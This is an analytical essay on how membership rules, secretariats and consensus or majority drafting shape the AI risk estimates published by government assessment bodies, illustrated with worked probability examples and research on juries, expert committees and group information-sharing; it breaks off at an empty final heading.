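# How membership and consensus drafting shape government assessments of AI risk

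## Bodies that assess AI risk for governments, and how they agree on a text

Governments rarely have enough specialists to judge how capable AI systems are or how much harm they could do, so they ask groups of people to do it for them. An assessment body is a group that one or more governments set up or commission to judge the state of a risk, whether or not it also advises on policy. Some consist of academics from dozens of countries, others of officials who all work for the same president. A member institution is an agency, ministry or state that has a seat in such a body or nominates someone to it. Most assessment bodies have to combine many opinions into one text, and how they do it can change what the reader learns.

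The text usually mixes capability estimates with threat estimates. A capability estimate is a judgement of what AI systems can do now or will be able to do by a given date. For example, the UN scientific panel's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026) cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. A threat estimate is a judgement of how likely and how severe a harm is, given the capabilities, the actors who might use them and the defences in their way. The panel also wrote that advanced AI may allow novices to do harm in cybersecurity, biotechnology and several other fields. This is only part of a threat estimate, because it names an actor and a kind of harm but not the harm's likelihood or severity. A complete estimate might be that, within a year, criminals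 using AI will more likely than not shut down a hospital for several days in at least one country.

The capability estimate can rise while the threat estimate stays the same. For example, AI systems may get much better at writing attack code while hospitals get better at keeping attackers out. Two ministries can therefore agree entirely about what the software does and still disagree about the danger.

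### Four kinds of body

An international expert panel brings together scientists from many countries to review published research and write a synthesis. Members usually serve in a personal capacity, though governments tend to help choose them. Examples include the UN panel and the group behind the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned after its 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) draws on it in proposing a "Commission on Frontier AI".

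An interagency task force consists of officials from several departments of one government. Each seat belongs to an institution with its own duties and budget, and the official who fills it speaks for that institution. One example is the American Super Intelligence Force of October 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the director of national intelligence chairs it, and it has 120 days to report to the president.

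An outside advisory council consists of people from universities, companies and civil society who advise a head of government or an agency part-time and therefore rely heavily on staff. The US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology is a familiar example. The European Union's scientific panel on AI, to which the Commission appointed 60 experts in June 2026, is close to this type (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Unusually for such a body, it can send a formal warning about a model (a "qualified alert") to the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces the AI Act.

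A testing institute produces its own evidence. Its staff get access to a model, give it tasks such as breaking into a practice network, count how often it succeeds and write up the result. Managers approve the text, so the institute doesn't need agreement among members, but it may depend on the developer's goodwill for access. These types of body overlap. Britain's institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, also hosted the staff who organised the International AI Safety Report (UK government, 2025).

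### From mandate to release

A report passes through roughly six stages, and a member institution can influence the text at each of them, by different means.

A body's mandate limits what its reports can cover. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, states negotiated the terms of the UN panel in the General Assembly and limited it to the non-military domain. A finding about an army's use of AI in cyberattacks would presumably fall outside its reports, however good the evidence. This influence is hard to spot later because nobody has to soften a finding that the mandate already excludes.

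These bodies choose their members in different ways. For the International AI Safety Report, each participating government nominates one person to an advisory panel. The members listed in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* include Canada's chief science adviser and a Brazilian professor of computer science. The UN Secretary-General chose 40 people from more than 2,600 applicants, and the General Assembly appointed them. The European Commission selects experts within limits it set in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025): at most 60 experts, none employed by an AI provider, and between one and three nationals of each participating country if suitable people apply.

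The secretariat, the permanent staff who organise the work, often writes the first draft, and everyone else must then argue to remove what they don't want in it. The staff still have influence when outside authors write the draft. The rules for the first International AI Safety Report, in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), let the chair appoint the writers, but the secretariat advises on whom to appoint and later coordinates the edits. For the EU panel, the Commission may name a rapporteur and two contributors for each task, and the AI Office, which receives the panel's advice, also supplies part of its secretariat. A member institution that hosts or lends staff can influence the text early without filing a comment.

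The IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval, and Publication* then provide for three rounds of review, first by experts, then by governments and experts together, and finally by governments alone on the summary. The advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report meets at least twice while the writers work, and the secretariat collates the panel members' requests. At this stage a member institution can request any change, but it generally has to persuade the writers to make it.

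Under line-by-line approval, government delegates must agree to each sentence of a summary before the body can publish it. The climate panel, the IPCC, works this way, and so does IPBES, its counterpart for biodiversity. In both, governments only "accept" the long chapters underneath, without going through them sentence by sentence. Changes to the summary can still lead to changes in the chapters, because the IPCC (2024) allows later edits to keep them consistent with the summary. Ho and colleagues suggested the line-by-line method for an AI commission if legitimacy was its main concern. The UN panel on AI has no such stage and does not submit its findings to the UN for approval. In an interagency task force, the draft commonly circulates until each department has signed it off, a process known as clearance.

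A government's last chance to intervene in an assessment is when it is due for release. Delaying or withholding a report leaves its text unchanged but may have more effect than any edit. The secretariat of the EU panel must publish the panel's opinions, except where that would disclose trade secrets, confidential business information or the Union's strategic interests. The Super Intelligence Force gives its findings to the president and his chief of staff.

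### Five decision rules and one disputed sentence

Suppose an assessment body has five members and its draft contains this estimate: "Within twelve months an AI-assisted cyberattack will probably (about 70%) shut down a hospital for several days in at least one member country." Suppose also that the members, if asked in private, would put the probability at 85, 75, 70, 60 and 25 per cent. The sceptic, at 25 per cent, thinks that criminals manage such attacks well without AI and that AI will add little.

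**Unanimity** means that every member must actively agree, so an abstention blocks the text just as a refusal does. The sceptic cannot sign a sentence that says "probably". To get five signatures, the others must cut the sentence or find wording that members who put the probability at 25 per cent and at 85 per cent can both sign. They could write "AI could contribute to attacks on hospitals", for example, which omits the probability and the date.

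**No objection** is a weaker condition, and is what diplomats normally mean by consensus. InforMEA, the UN's information portal for environmental treaties, defines consensus as the absence of any formal, explicit objection, and leaves the presiding officer to judge whether the meeting has reached it. *The meaning of consensus in the context of multilateral disarmament* (2026) points out that a state may join a consensus and keep its reservations. In consensus drafting, the authors revise the text until no member objects. What happens to the hospital sentence then depends on how much the sceptic minds. The 70 per cent may stay in if speaking up is embarrassing, or if the draft was circulated by email with a deadline after which silence counted as consent. A sceptic with firm instructions from a ministry can still force the change to "could", as under unanimity.

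**Majority** rule lets a text through when more than a set share of members support it. The rule needs to state both the share and the group it is a share of. The EU panel can send a qualified alert only if a simple majority of all its members support it, or 31 of 60 experts, so failing to reply has the same effect as voting no. Only a third of the members, or 20, need to agree to ask the Commission to demand documents from an AI company. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed a higher threshold for a UN panel, under which an advisory council could revise the report's language if two thirds of the council approved each amendment.

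A text can have the support of a large majority and still fail under a consensus rule. In March 2013 Syria, Iran and North Korea objected to the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus, and the conference failed to adopt it. Days later the General Assembly adopted the treaty by 154 votes to three, with 23 abstentions, according to DIPublico's *What is the Meaning of “Consensus” in International Decision Making?* Under majority voting, the hospital sentence would also pass, by four to one, with its 70 per cent figure unchanged. The report would omit the sceptic's view unless the rules allowed recorded dissent, which is a named or attributed disagreement in the report itself. But majority voting protects the sentence only while most members support it. In a body with three sceptics, the same rule would remove the sentence, and the report would omit the view of the member at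 85 per cent instead.

**Chair's discretion** means that members advise and the chair settles the wording. The first International AI Safety Report used this rule. Its chair had to seek consensus but had the final decision on content, "including wording in the final version", and panel members who still disagreed could have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. Under this rule, a chair who finds the draft convincing can keep the 70 per cent and note the sceptic's view in a footnote, while one who agrees with the sceptic could print 30 per cent and footnote the other four members' view, so the estimate depends a good deal on who appointed the chair.

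**Parallel publication of separate judgements** does away with the common text. Each member publishes an estimate with reasons, side by side: 85, 75, 70, 60, 25. The reader can see that four of the five think the attack more likely than not and that one strongly disagrees. It is harder for a minister to quote, and somebody in the minister's office now has to do the weighing. (Pooling, which combines the numbers by a fixed formula and without bargaining, would give 63 per cent as the mean or 70 as the median.)

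Bodies that assess AI risk often leave vague how much agreement a text needs. The UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity*, from 2024, represents a "majority consensus", and the UN panel's 2026 report represents a "broad consensus". Both state, in almost identical words, that no member need endorse every point and that agreement is broad "but not unilateral", where the drafters presumably meant unanimous. A reader cannot tell from either phrase how many objections it would have taken to keep a sentence out. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, criticised the later text for not explaining how the panel decides content when its members do not agree.

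### Concession, dilution and distortion

A concession is a change of wording or number that a member accepts to get agreement rather than because of new evidence. Suppose a sceptic shows the other members, who put a risk at 70 per cent, that most recent hospital shutdowns involved no AI. If this convinces them that 50 per cent is right, lowering their estimate is not a concession. If they still believe 70 per cent but write "could" to meet a deadline, they have made a concession, even though the published text may be the same in both cases.

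Dilution is the information or force that a text loses through concessions, compared with what the evidence or the members' own estimates supported. For example, the word "could" is compatible with a probability of 25 per cent or 85 per cent, so a hospital administrator deciding whether to pay for backup systems learns very little from it. Some concessions cause no dilution, such as when a member gives way on which of two paragraphs comes first.

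Distortion is a wider term that covers any systematic gap, upward or downward, between the published estimate and the one the evidence supports. Members who keep giving way to an alarmed colleague will publish estimates that are too high. Distortion can also arise when nobody concedes anything. Five sceptics would quickly agree on 25 per cent, even if the evidence supported 70. The gap must be systematic because one bad estimate may just be a mistake.

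Weak wording alone does not show that an assessment was diluted, because weak evidence calls for weak wording. A claim of dilution therefore needs a benchmark for comparison, and the three available are all imperfect.

An earlier draft is the easiest evidence to use if it has leaked or the body has published it, because a researcher can compare it with the final text and list the changes. But authors who expect objections may include claims they are willing to give up, so the final text can look diluted when it has lost only those claims. Cautious authors soften the text before anyone objects, so the softening doesn't appear in the comparison. Researchers also need some record of why each change was made to distinguish concessions from corrections.

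Collecting members' private estimates before the bargaining starts avoids the problem of strategic drafts. Maria Ressa, co-chair of the UN panel, told the General Assembly in June 2026 that scientists who must agree "build toward the center", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Testing that remark would require the forty members' own estimates from before they met. Private estimates cannot expose an error that all the members share, however, so the body of five sceptics would pass such a test.

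Of the three benchmarks, only comparison with later events can reveal a badly chosen membership as well as a badly negotiated text. It works best for capability estimates, which people can often check within months. Threat estimates are harder to check because a warning may lead hospitals to improve their defences, and if the attack then fails, the warning looks wrong. A single event is also weak evidence of a forecast's accuracy. About seven in ten forecasts made at 70 per cent should come true, but it takes many forecasts to see whether they do. Statements that something "could" happen cannot be scored because they give no probability.

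There are three competing views of these bodies. The first is that consensus drafting weakens findings, because a body that must satisfy every member publishes less than the evidence supports. The second is that it instead makes findings more reliable, because claims that survive review by hostile readers contain fewer errors and are harder for governments to disown. The third is that membership determines the estimate, because whoever chooses the members and staff largely settles the answer before drafting begins.

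## The argument that consensus drafting weakens findings

Suppose several government departments are drafting a report on AI-assisted attacks on the power grid. Under unanimity or a no-objection rule, any department that finds a sentence too strong can block it without persuading the others. The others then have to change its mind or publish the report without the sentence.

The departments also have different interests. A finding that AI makes grid attacks much more likely could oblige the energy ministry to buy new equipment and embarrass a trade ministry that has just courted an AI company. The same finding could bring the cybersecurity agency a bigger budget. These interests can affect the assessment even if every official is honest. Officials whose departments would suffer from a finding tend to ask for more proof of it, and they can usually point to a real weakness in the evidence.

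Officials can usually object to a finding with little effort or risk, and few people see them do it. An official might ask for "may" in place of "will probably" when the drafters have many other comments to settle before a deadline, and the report's readers never learn of the request. If the report covers the risk of an attack and one later happens, nobody can trace the weaker wording to the department that wanted it.

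If this is right, the drafters will weaken a sentence until the most reluctant department stops objecting, so the published wording will mostly reflect what that department would tolerate. New evidence that persuades only the other departments won't change the text, because they were already willing to sign stronger wording.

### Underdal's law

The political scientist Arild Underdal put the argument in general form in a 1980 book on the management of North-East Atlantic fisheries, calling it the law of the least ambitious programme. Where states can act together only if all the significant parties agree, and judge a proposal only on its merits, they will adopt no more than "those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party" (quoted in Hovi and Sprinz 2006, *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*). Underdal also assumed that each state chooses its position by the consequences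 it expects and cares only about its own gains. He accepted that arguments, side payments or pressure sometimes move a reluctant state. In 1998 he narrowed the law to "pivotal" parties, those the others can't do without.

Veto power is more common in practice than in written rules. Hovi and Sprinz reproduce figures from a database of international environmental agreements showing that unanimity or consensus made up 47 per cent of the formal decision rules but 79 per cent of the rules members followed in practice. An assessment body may therefore never hold a vote, even if its statutes allow one.

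Underdal was writing about measures such as catch limits, which cost a fishing state money every season. A sentence in a report affects a member's interests only if somebody acts on it. His law should therefore apply best to the findings that bear most directly on a decision, such as a headline probability that would trigger new rules, and less well to a technical chapter that few ministers will read.

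Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) extend the worry to AI in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which came out of a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to quantify AI risks. Some participants liked the idea of a counterpart to the IPCC that would compare independently built risk models and publish an overall view. But according to the paper, the IPCC's consensus structure exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates, and an AI body "would face similar pressures".

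The paper asserts this but doesn't test it. The claim resembles an older charge that climate scientists are "erring on the side of least drama". The paper says that the IPCC understated the pace of climate change "relative to the upper range of model projections". This is a poor benchmark because a central estimate normally falls below the upper range even when nobody has made concessions.

The pressure also comes from a different source. Jackson and colleagues expect it to come from AI developers, who want their systems to look safe. Developers don't usually have a seat from which to veto a sentence, so they would have to persuade a government that has one. This seems plausible for a country whose economy depends heavily on AI companies, but it adds a step to the argument. One reason to take downward concessions seriously is that workshop participants thought many current risk models give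 only a lower bound, because each covers only a few of the ways things could go wrong. If so, a member who bargains the figure down is lowering an estimate that was already too low.

### Three agencies and one number

Suppose three agencies privately put the chance of a particular AI-enabled harm next year at 2, 10 and 40 per cent, and the government has said it will act if the chance reaches 15 per cent.

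The government could pool these figures by taking their mean, 17.3 per cent, or their median, 10 per cent. A third method takes the geometric mean of the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, or p / (1 − p). The three agencies' odds are 0.0204, 0.111 and 0.667, and the cube root of their product is about 0.115. Dividing 0.115 by 1.115 converts the result back into a probability, 10.3 per cent.

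Suppose the agencies now negotiate, and none will sign a figure more than three times its own. The agency at 2 per cent will accept at most 6 per cent, the agency at 10 per cent will accept at most 30, and the agency at 40 per cent has no effective limit, so the agreed figure can't go above 6 per cent. Of the four results, only the mean reaches the government's threshold.

The table adds two variations, in which one agency changes its estimate and the other two keep theirs.

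| Method | 2%, 10%, 40% | Lowest falls to 0.1% | Highest rises to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 17.3% | 16.7% | 30.7% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 10.3% | 4.0% | 17.3% |
| Highest figure all three will sign | 6% | 0.3% | 6% |

The negotiated figure depends entirely on the lowest estimate. The agency at 40 per cent could find alarming new evidence and double its estimate without changing the text. Pooling with either an arithmetic or a geometric mean gives every agency's estimate some influence, but agencies can manipulate the result. One that wants a high arithmetic mean can inflate its estimate, and one that wants a low geometric mean can report a figure close to zero.

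The figure of 6 per cent assumes that agencies refuse numbers far above their own estimates but not numbers far below them. If each also refused to sign anything under a third of its own estimate, the agency at 40 per cent would insist on at least 13.3 per cent, the agency at 2 per cent would still accept no more than 6, and no number would satisfy both. The veto argument therefore depends on members objecting more firmly to overstatement than to understatement. That may often be true where a high figure obliges somebody to spend money, but it is much less obvious where officials expect blame for failing to predict a disaster.

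When the drafters cannot agree on a number, they can use vague wording, like the "could" in the hospital sentence, and write that the harm "cannot be ruled out". That phrase is true even if the probability is one in a million, so it doesn't help an official with a 15 per cent threshold. A nervous reader may still take it for a serious warning, so vague wording doesn't always make a danger seem smaller.

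Both "6 per cent" and "cannot be ruled out" also hide why the agencies disagree. Jackson and colleagues point out that when risk models disagree, the disagreement shows which assumptions matter most. The agency at 2 per cent may think that criminals lack the skill to use the software, while the agency at 40 per cent thinks they can hire people who have it. A reader who knew this could investigate whether such hiring is possible, but a reader who saw only the agreed wording wouldn't know to look into it.

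### What a signature reveals under unanimity

The argument so far assumes that members know what they think and bargain over it. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed in *Convicting the Innocent* that a unanimity rule can cause errors even among people who all want the right answer. They studied juries, but a body that needs every member's signature to issue a warning is in a similar position, with the warning in place of the conviction.

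In models of this kind, each juror has a private, imperfect clue about the defendant's guilt. The jurors vote simultaneously without talking first, and one vote for acquittal is enough to acquit. A juror's vote therefore matters only if all the others vote to convict, so a careful juror decides how to vote by assuming they have.

Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely before any clues, and each clue is right 80 per cent of the time. One of twelve jurors has a clue that points to innocence. If the other eleven vote according to their clues and all vote to convict, there are eleven clues for guilt and one against, so the odds of guilt are about a million to one (four to the tenth power). The juror should ignore the clue and convict. But every other juror can reason the same way, and when they do, a vote to convict reveals less about the voter's clue. In the model's equilibrium, jurors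 with a clue of innocence vote to convict some of the time.

With these numbers, and with jurors who want to convict whenever guilt is more likely than not, a unanimous jury of three convicts 7.9 per cent of innocent defendants and acquits 37 per cent of guilty ones. A unanimous jury of twelve acquits about the same share of the guilty and convicts 13.9 per cent of the innocent. If seven votes out of twelve were enough to convict and jurors followed their clues, the jury would convict 0.4 per cent of the innocent and acquit 1.9 per cent of the guilty. This agrees with Feddersen and Pesendorfer's general result that unanimity can make both kinds of error common and that a larger jury may convict more innocent people.

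For an assessment body, this would lead to false warnings as well as missed ones. An official with private doubts might sign a warning because the other departments seem sure and presumably know something. The result is a reason to distrust unanimity, but it doesn't support the claim that unanimity always weakens findings.

The argument also depends on jurors not talking before they vote. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) separately considers two changes to the model: allowing a mistrial when the jury can't agree, and letting jurors communicate to a limited extent before voting. Under fairly general conditions, each change makes honest voting an equilibrium, in which no juror can do better by changing their vote alone. Unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule. Members of assessment bodies talk for months, so the version with communication seems closer to their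 work. But talk is most informative among people who want the same thing, and an energy ministry that fears for its budget has a reason to withhold some of its evidence.

The experimental evidence is mixed. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), groups of three or six people faced a jury-like problem under majority or unanimity rule, with and without discussion. Under unanimity, many people voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own clue pointed the other way, roughly as the theory predicts, but the groups' verdicts did not match its predictions. Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought".

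### Why experts hide disagreement

Experts may also hide their disagreements because an open split makes them look incompetent. *On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2007) models this. In the simplest version, two experts decide for the public whether to go ahead with a project whose value is uncertain. Each expert is either competent and sees the truth, or incompetent and in effect guesses, and neither knows which they are. The experts share their views in private and vote. The public sees the decision but doesn't learn whether it was right. Both experts care about the project's value and about how competent the public thinks they are.

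Suppose that competent experts always see the same thing, so that if two experts disagree, at least one must be incompetent. Suppose also that the public starts by giving each a 50 per cent chance of being competent. It should raise that estimate to 60 per cent if it learns that their private views matched, and lower it to 33 per cent if it learns that they differed. Both experts, including the one who lost the argument, therefore have equal reason to deny that they disagreed, and the committee shows what Visser and Swank call "a united front".

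Consensus drafting hides information from the reader even when nobody has used a veto and the published figure is correct. Agencies that put a risk at 2, 10 and 40 per cent would appear to agree, and a minister would have no idea how uncertain the published figure was. *When Consensus Acquits* goes further and argues that when somebody may have captured a panel of judges, the panel's unanimity is hard to distinguish from honest agreement, so a lone dissent may deserve more trust.

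Records from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, fit the theory fairly well. Swank, Swank and Visser (2007), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, looked at 64 of its meetings between 1989 and 1997. Voting members spoke against the chairman's proposal 75 times, and in 43 of those cases they then voted for it. No member can block a decision alone, so the pressure to conform doesn't depend on a veto.

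In 1993 the Federal Open Market Committee agreed to publish transcripts of its meetings after five years. Spoken dissents fell from 48 in the four years before 1993 to 27 in the four years after it. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, described the chairman, Alan Greenspan, calling on board members before meetings to secure their votes. Swank and colleagues suspect that the real discussion moved to these earlier conversations, though they call the evidence suggestive, partly because Greenspan dominated the committee. Even so, it is a reason to doubt that publishing a committee's minutes would stop its members from making quiet concessions.

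Committee members concealed less in a laboratory test than the model predicts. Renes and Visser (2024), in *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them*, put people in two-member committees and had others rate their ability. In some groups, the members' pay rose with their ratings. In theory, these members should all make the same confident statements whatever they had privately seen, but about half made statements that depended on what they had seen.

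One result of the model also goes against the weakening argument. If the project is worth going ahead with only when both experts favour it, the public can infer from a decision to go ahead that they agreed, whereas a decision to hold back may mean that they split. Experts who care enough about their reputations will therefore sometimes go ahead when they shouldn't. If going ahead means issuing a public warning, such a body would warn too often. The experiment only partly supports this. Evaluators rated committees more highly for taking the risky option, but Renes and Visser didn't find that committees with reputations at stake took it wrongly more often than the others.

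How far the result applies to governments depends on what their agencies disagree about. The two experts in the model start with the same expectations and differ only in what they have since observed and how much they care about their image. In the 2005 version of their paper, Visser and Swank remark that if members also disagreed at the outset about the project's value, unanimity would probably stall decisions, because the "most conservative member" would matter so much. This is close to Underdal's law. Agencies whose estimates are 2 and 40 per cent have probably read many of the same reports, so their starting assumptions may well differ.

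### Vetoes on reassuring sentences

A member can also veto a reassuring finding. If the draft says "the risk is low", the agency that puts the risk at 40 per cent can refuse to sign, and the drafters then remove the statement or make it vague. Whether a veto makes the text more or less alarming depends on who objects and on what will be printed if nobody agrees.

Hovi and Sprinz make the same criticism of Underdal's law. Underdal assumed that if talks fail, each state acts on its own, but in an established organisation the existing arrangement often continues. A unanimity rule then keeps that arrangement in place until every member agrees to change it. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have blocked sanctions on Iraq in 1990. Once the sanctions were in force, any permanent member could block their removal, so the deciding power shifted from the states that had doubts about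 sanctions to those that wanted them.

The drafters of an annual report might start from last year's text and change only what everyone agrees to change. A warning that was justified two years ago may then stay in after hospitals have improved their defences, because one member wants to keep it. A reassuring sentence could also stay in after the evidence no longer supports it. A body's first report has no earlier text to start from, so a warning goes in only if everyone agrees to it, which favours a member who would rather not publish one.

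Even then, the reluctant member may not get its way. In the 1980s, when European governments negotiated limits on pollution from large power stations, Britain wanted the weakest rules and had a veto. Other governments compensated Britain's allies until it stood alone, and Britain gave way. The veto argument assumes that a member can block agreement with little penalty and little attention. A member is under much more pressure to give way when it is the last to object to a report due to the president the next day.

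The order of votes also affects the outcome. Hovi and Sprinz describe two members who must agree on either a strong proposal or a weak one, where both members prefer either proposal to nothing. If they vote on the strong one first, the reluctant member rejects it, knowing that the weak one will pass next. If they vote on the weak one first, the ambitious member rejects it, and the reluctant member must then choose between the strong proposal and nothing. A chair can therefore win unanimous approval for a strong sentence by leaving it until last.

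Some bodies that assess AI, such as the EU panel and the advisory panel of the first International AI Safety Report, don't give their members a formal veto. The argument there depends on members deferring informally, as the interest-rate setters did when they spoke against a proposal and then voted for it. Joint drafting also doesn't reliably produce caution. In 2002, American agencies agreed a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons that greatly overstated the threat.

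The reluctant member may be right. If the true chance of the harm in the three-agency example is 2 per cent, the negotiated 6 per cent is closer to it than any of the pooled figures, and the mean would have led the government to act on a remote danger. The negotiated figure is more accurate than the median whenever the true chance is below 8 per cent, and more accurate than the mean whenever it is below about 11.7 per cent. If the true chance is 40 per cent, the concession was a serious mistake. An agency may hold out for a low figure because it knows the defences better than anyone else, or because it would have to pay for better ones. A veto gives it the same power over the text in either case, so a reader who knows that a member forced the figure down still can't tell whether the figure became less accurate.

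## The argument that consensus drafting makes findings more reliable

An agency that would be hurt by a finding has good reason to look for mistakes in it. For example, an energy ministry that dislikes a warning about attacks on the power grid employs engineers who know which control systems connect to the internet, and it will have them read the draft more carefully than a friendly agency would. Defenders of consensus drafting therefore see the reluctant member as a useful reviewer. They also argue that critics can't easily dismiss a text that rivals have signed, and that governments can't easily disown one they have approved. Careful review may make a report more accurate, while signatures and approval make people more willing to accept it. These effects need to be tested separately, because a report can become more widely accepted even as it loses information.

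### Hostile reviewers

Members with different interests can catch errors that a report's drafters miss. Suppose a draft says that AI-assisted attacks on hospitals doubled last year. The drafters expected a rise, so they didn't check whether reporting rules had changed. A trade ministry that has courted an AI company checks the source and finds that a new law made hospitals report attacks they used to keep quiet about. Correcting the sentence would fix an error rather than concede a point to the ministry. An agency alarmed about AI can find the same kind of error in a reassuring sentence.

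In the strongest version of the argument, only evidence produces agreement. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, defines scientific consensus as general agreement among experts, based on rigorous evidence that builds up over time. Bommasani's model is the climate panel, whose authors, on this account, meet repeatedly to argue and don't vote. Where they can't agree, they use standard terms for likelihood so that the text shows the disagreement. A body that always worked this way would make no concessions. But under a no-objection rule, a sentence passes whether the evidence persuaded the doubters or they gave in to meet a deadline.

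Hostile reviewers are also better at removing claims than at adding them. Suppose a draft contains 20 claims, of which 15 are true, and the reviewers strike out four of the five false claims and six of the true ones. Nine of the ten remaining claims are true, so the share of true claims has risen from 75 to 90 per cent. But the report has also lost two fifths of its true claims, so both defenders and critics of consensus drafting could cite it as proof.

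The true claims lost in consensus drafting may be the ones about extreme risks. Bommasani accepts that the search for consensus leads the climate panel to favour numerical estimates of expected outcomes, because experts can agree on those, and that this may exclude or play down more extreme possibilities. AI experts also disagree most about extreme risks. Ho and colleagues wanted an expert commission partly because governments may have to act on some AI dangers before any harm appears, and have no widely accepted account of how the technology will develop. There is little evidence for claims about rare and severe harms until the harm happens, so a hostile reviewer can get them removed by raising a fair objection.

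Bommasani answers the charge that AI researchers disagree too much by proposing to start with measurement. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is might still agree on which tests of a system are valid, what they cost to run, and when the computing power used to train a model is a good guide to its risk. An executive order under President Biden used a threshold of 10^26 operations. Some researchers defend such thresholds, others call them poor proxies, and others would use them only alongside more direct measures. Agreement on these questions would improve capability estimates more than threat estimates, and it is probably easier to reach before anyone knows which companies' models will fail the test.

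### Averaging estimates and negotiating words

The belief that a group is more accurate than its members has an exact form:

squared error of the mean = average squared error − variance of the estimates

If one member's estimate is x, the mean of all the estimates is m and the true value is t, then the member's error, x − t, is the sum of (x − m) and (m − t). Squaring that sum gives the square of each part plus a cross term, 2(x − m)(m − t). The cross terms add up to zero across all the members, because the distances above the mean cancel the distances below it. The average squared error therefore equals the variance of the estimates plus the squared error of the mean, and subtracting the variance from both sides gives the formula.

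If the true chance is 15 per cent, the three agencies' estimates of 2, 10 and 40 per cent are off by 13, 5 and 25 percentage points. The squares of these errors are 169, 25 and 625, which average 273. The mean of the estimates is 17.33 per cent, which is off by only 2.33 points, and the square of that error is about 5.4. The difference between 273 and 5.4 is about 267.6, which is the variance of the three estimates.

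Variance can't be negative, so the squared error of the mean estimate is never larger than the members' average squared error. It can be much larger than the best member's, though. If the true chance is 2 per cent, the mean has a squared error of about 235, compared with 64 for the agency that estimated 10 per cent and zero for the agency that estimated 2 per cent.

The formula supports collecting separate estimates and averaging them, but negotiators do not do this. The highest figure that all three agencies would sign was 6 per cent. If the true value is 15 per cent, the squared error of that figure is 81, about fifteen times that of the mean. The formula cannot be applied to "AI could contribute to attacks on hospitals", which contains no number.

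Discussion before estimating can also make the average less accurate. Suppose the agencies hear the chair suggest 10 per cent and then give estimates of 8, 10 and 12. The average squared error of their individual estimates falls from 273 to about 28, so the typical agency is far more accurate. But the squared error of the mean, which is now 10 per cent, rises from 5.4 to 25. The earlier errors mostly cancelled out because they lay on both sides of the truth, but now all three estimates are too low.

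### Evidence that only some members hold

Defenders can reply that averaging combines people's conclusions but doesn't pool their evidence. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives an example. Three people must decide whether a suspect is guilty. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others don't. Each person counts two facts against one and thinks the suspect is guilty, so any vote or average gives the same verdict. If they share what they know, they find three exonerating facts and two incriminating ones.

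Government agencies often hold different evidence. A cybersecurity agency, a hospital regulator and a testing institute might each know something that the other two don't. By discussing what they know, they could reach an estimate that no formula could calculate from their separate estimates.

Psychologists call this a hidden profile, and groups are bad at finding it. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose among three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, and the other two had four of each. When every student read all the points, 83 per cent of 18 groups chose A. In 38 other groups, each student read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones. Only 18 per cent of these groups chose A, even though the members of each group had the full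 list between them and the experimenters had warned them that the others might know things they didn't.

Discussion mostly strengthened whatever the students already believed. In one version of the experiment, 61 per cent preferred candidate B before the discussion and 75 per cent did after it. Afterwards, they remembered more of the winning candidate's good points, which most of them had read beforehand.

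Stasser and Titus gave some groups information that split them between B and C, expecting the disagreement to make them search more thoroughly and discover A. These groups did no better. All seven groups that found A despite the scattered information had at least two members who favoured A from the start. This is a problem for the case for hostile review, which relies on disagreement to bring out evidence. But the students had nothing to lose from the outcome, and a ministry facing a large bill would probably search harder.

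Later research has mostly confirmed the pattern. *Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) combined 72 studies covering almost 4,800 groups. Groups that shared more information performed better, with a correlation of 0.42 after correction for measurement error, but groups tended to spend more time on what everyone already knew. This tendency was stronger in tasks that called for judgement, as threat estimates do, than in tasks with a demonstrably right answer, although only four studies covered judgement tasks. Groups of similar people also shared more than mixed groups, which had more to gain from sharing. Another meta-analysis, by Lu and colleagues, covered 65 studies and found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the information was scattered than when everyone had all of it, according to *Interpersonal heart rate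 synchrony predicts effective information processing*.

What the members discuss matters a great deal. In an experiment in *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The quality of their decisions depended only on how much they discussed information that a single member held. Even sharing all the information may not be enough. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm* (Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, 2003), people received part of the evidence and then the record of a discussion that contained all of it, and they still hardly ever found the right answer.

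Unlike groups of students, assessment bodies work for months and have staff whose job is to collect evidence. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that groups with a structured discussion shared more information, and a written round of comments provides some structure. But ministries sometimes withhold evidence on purpose. The reply therefore succeeds as a defence of discussion, although there is some doubt about how well discussion works in practice. It is a weaker defence of consensus drafting, because members could share all their evidence and then write separate estimates without bargaining over wording.

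### What a rival's signature is worth

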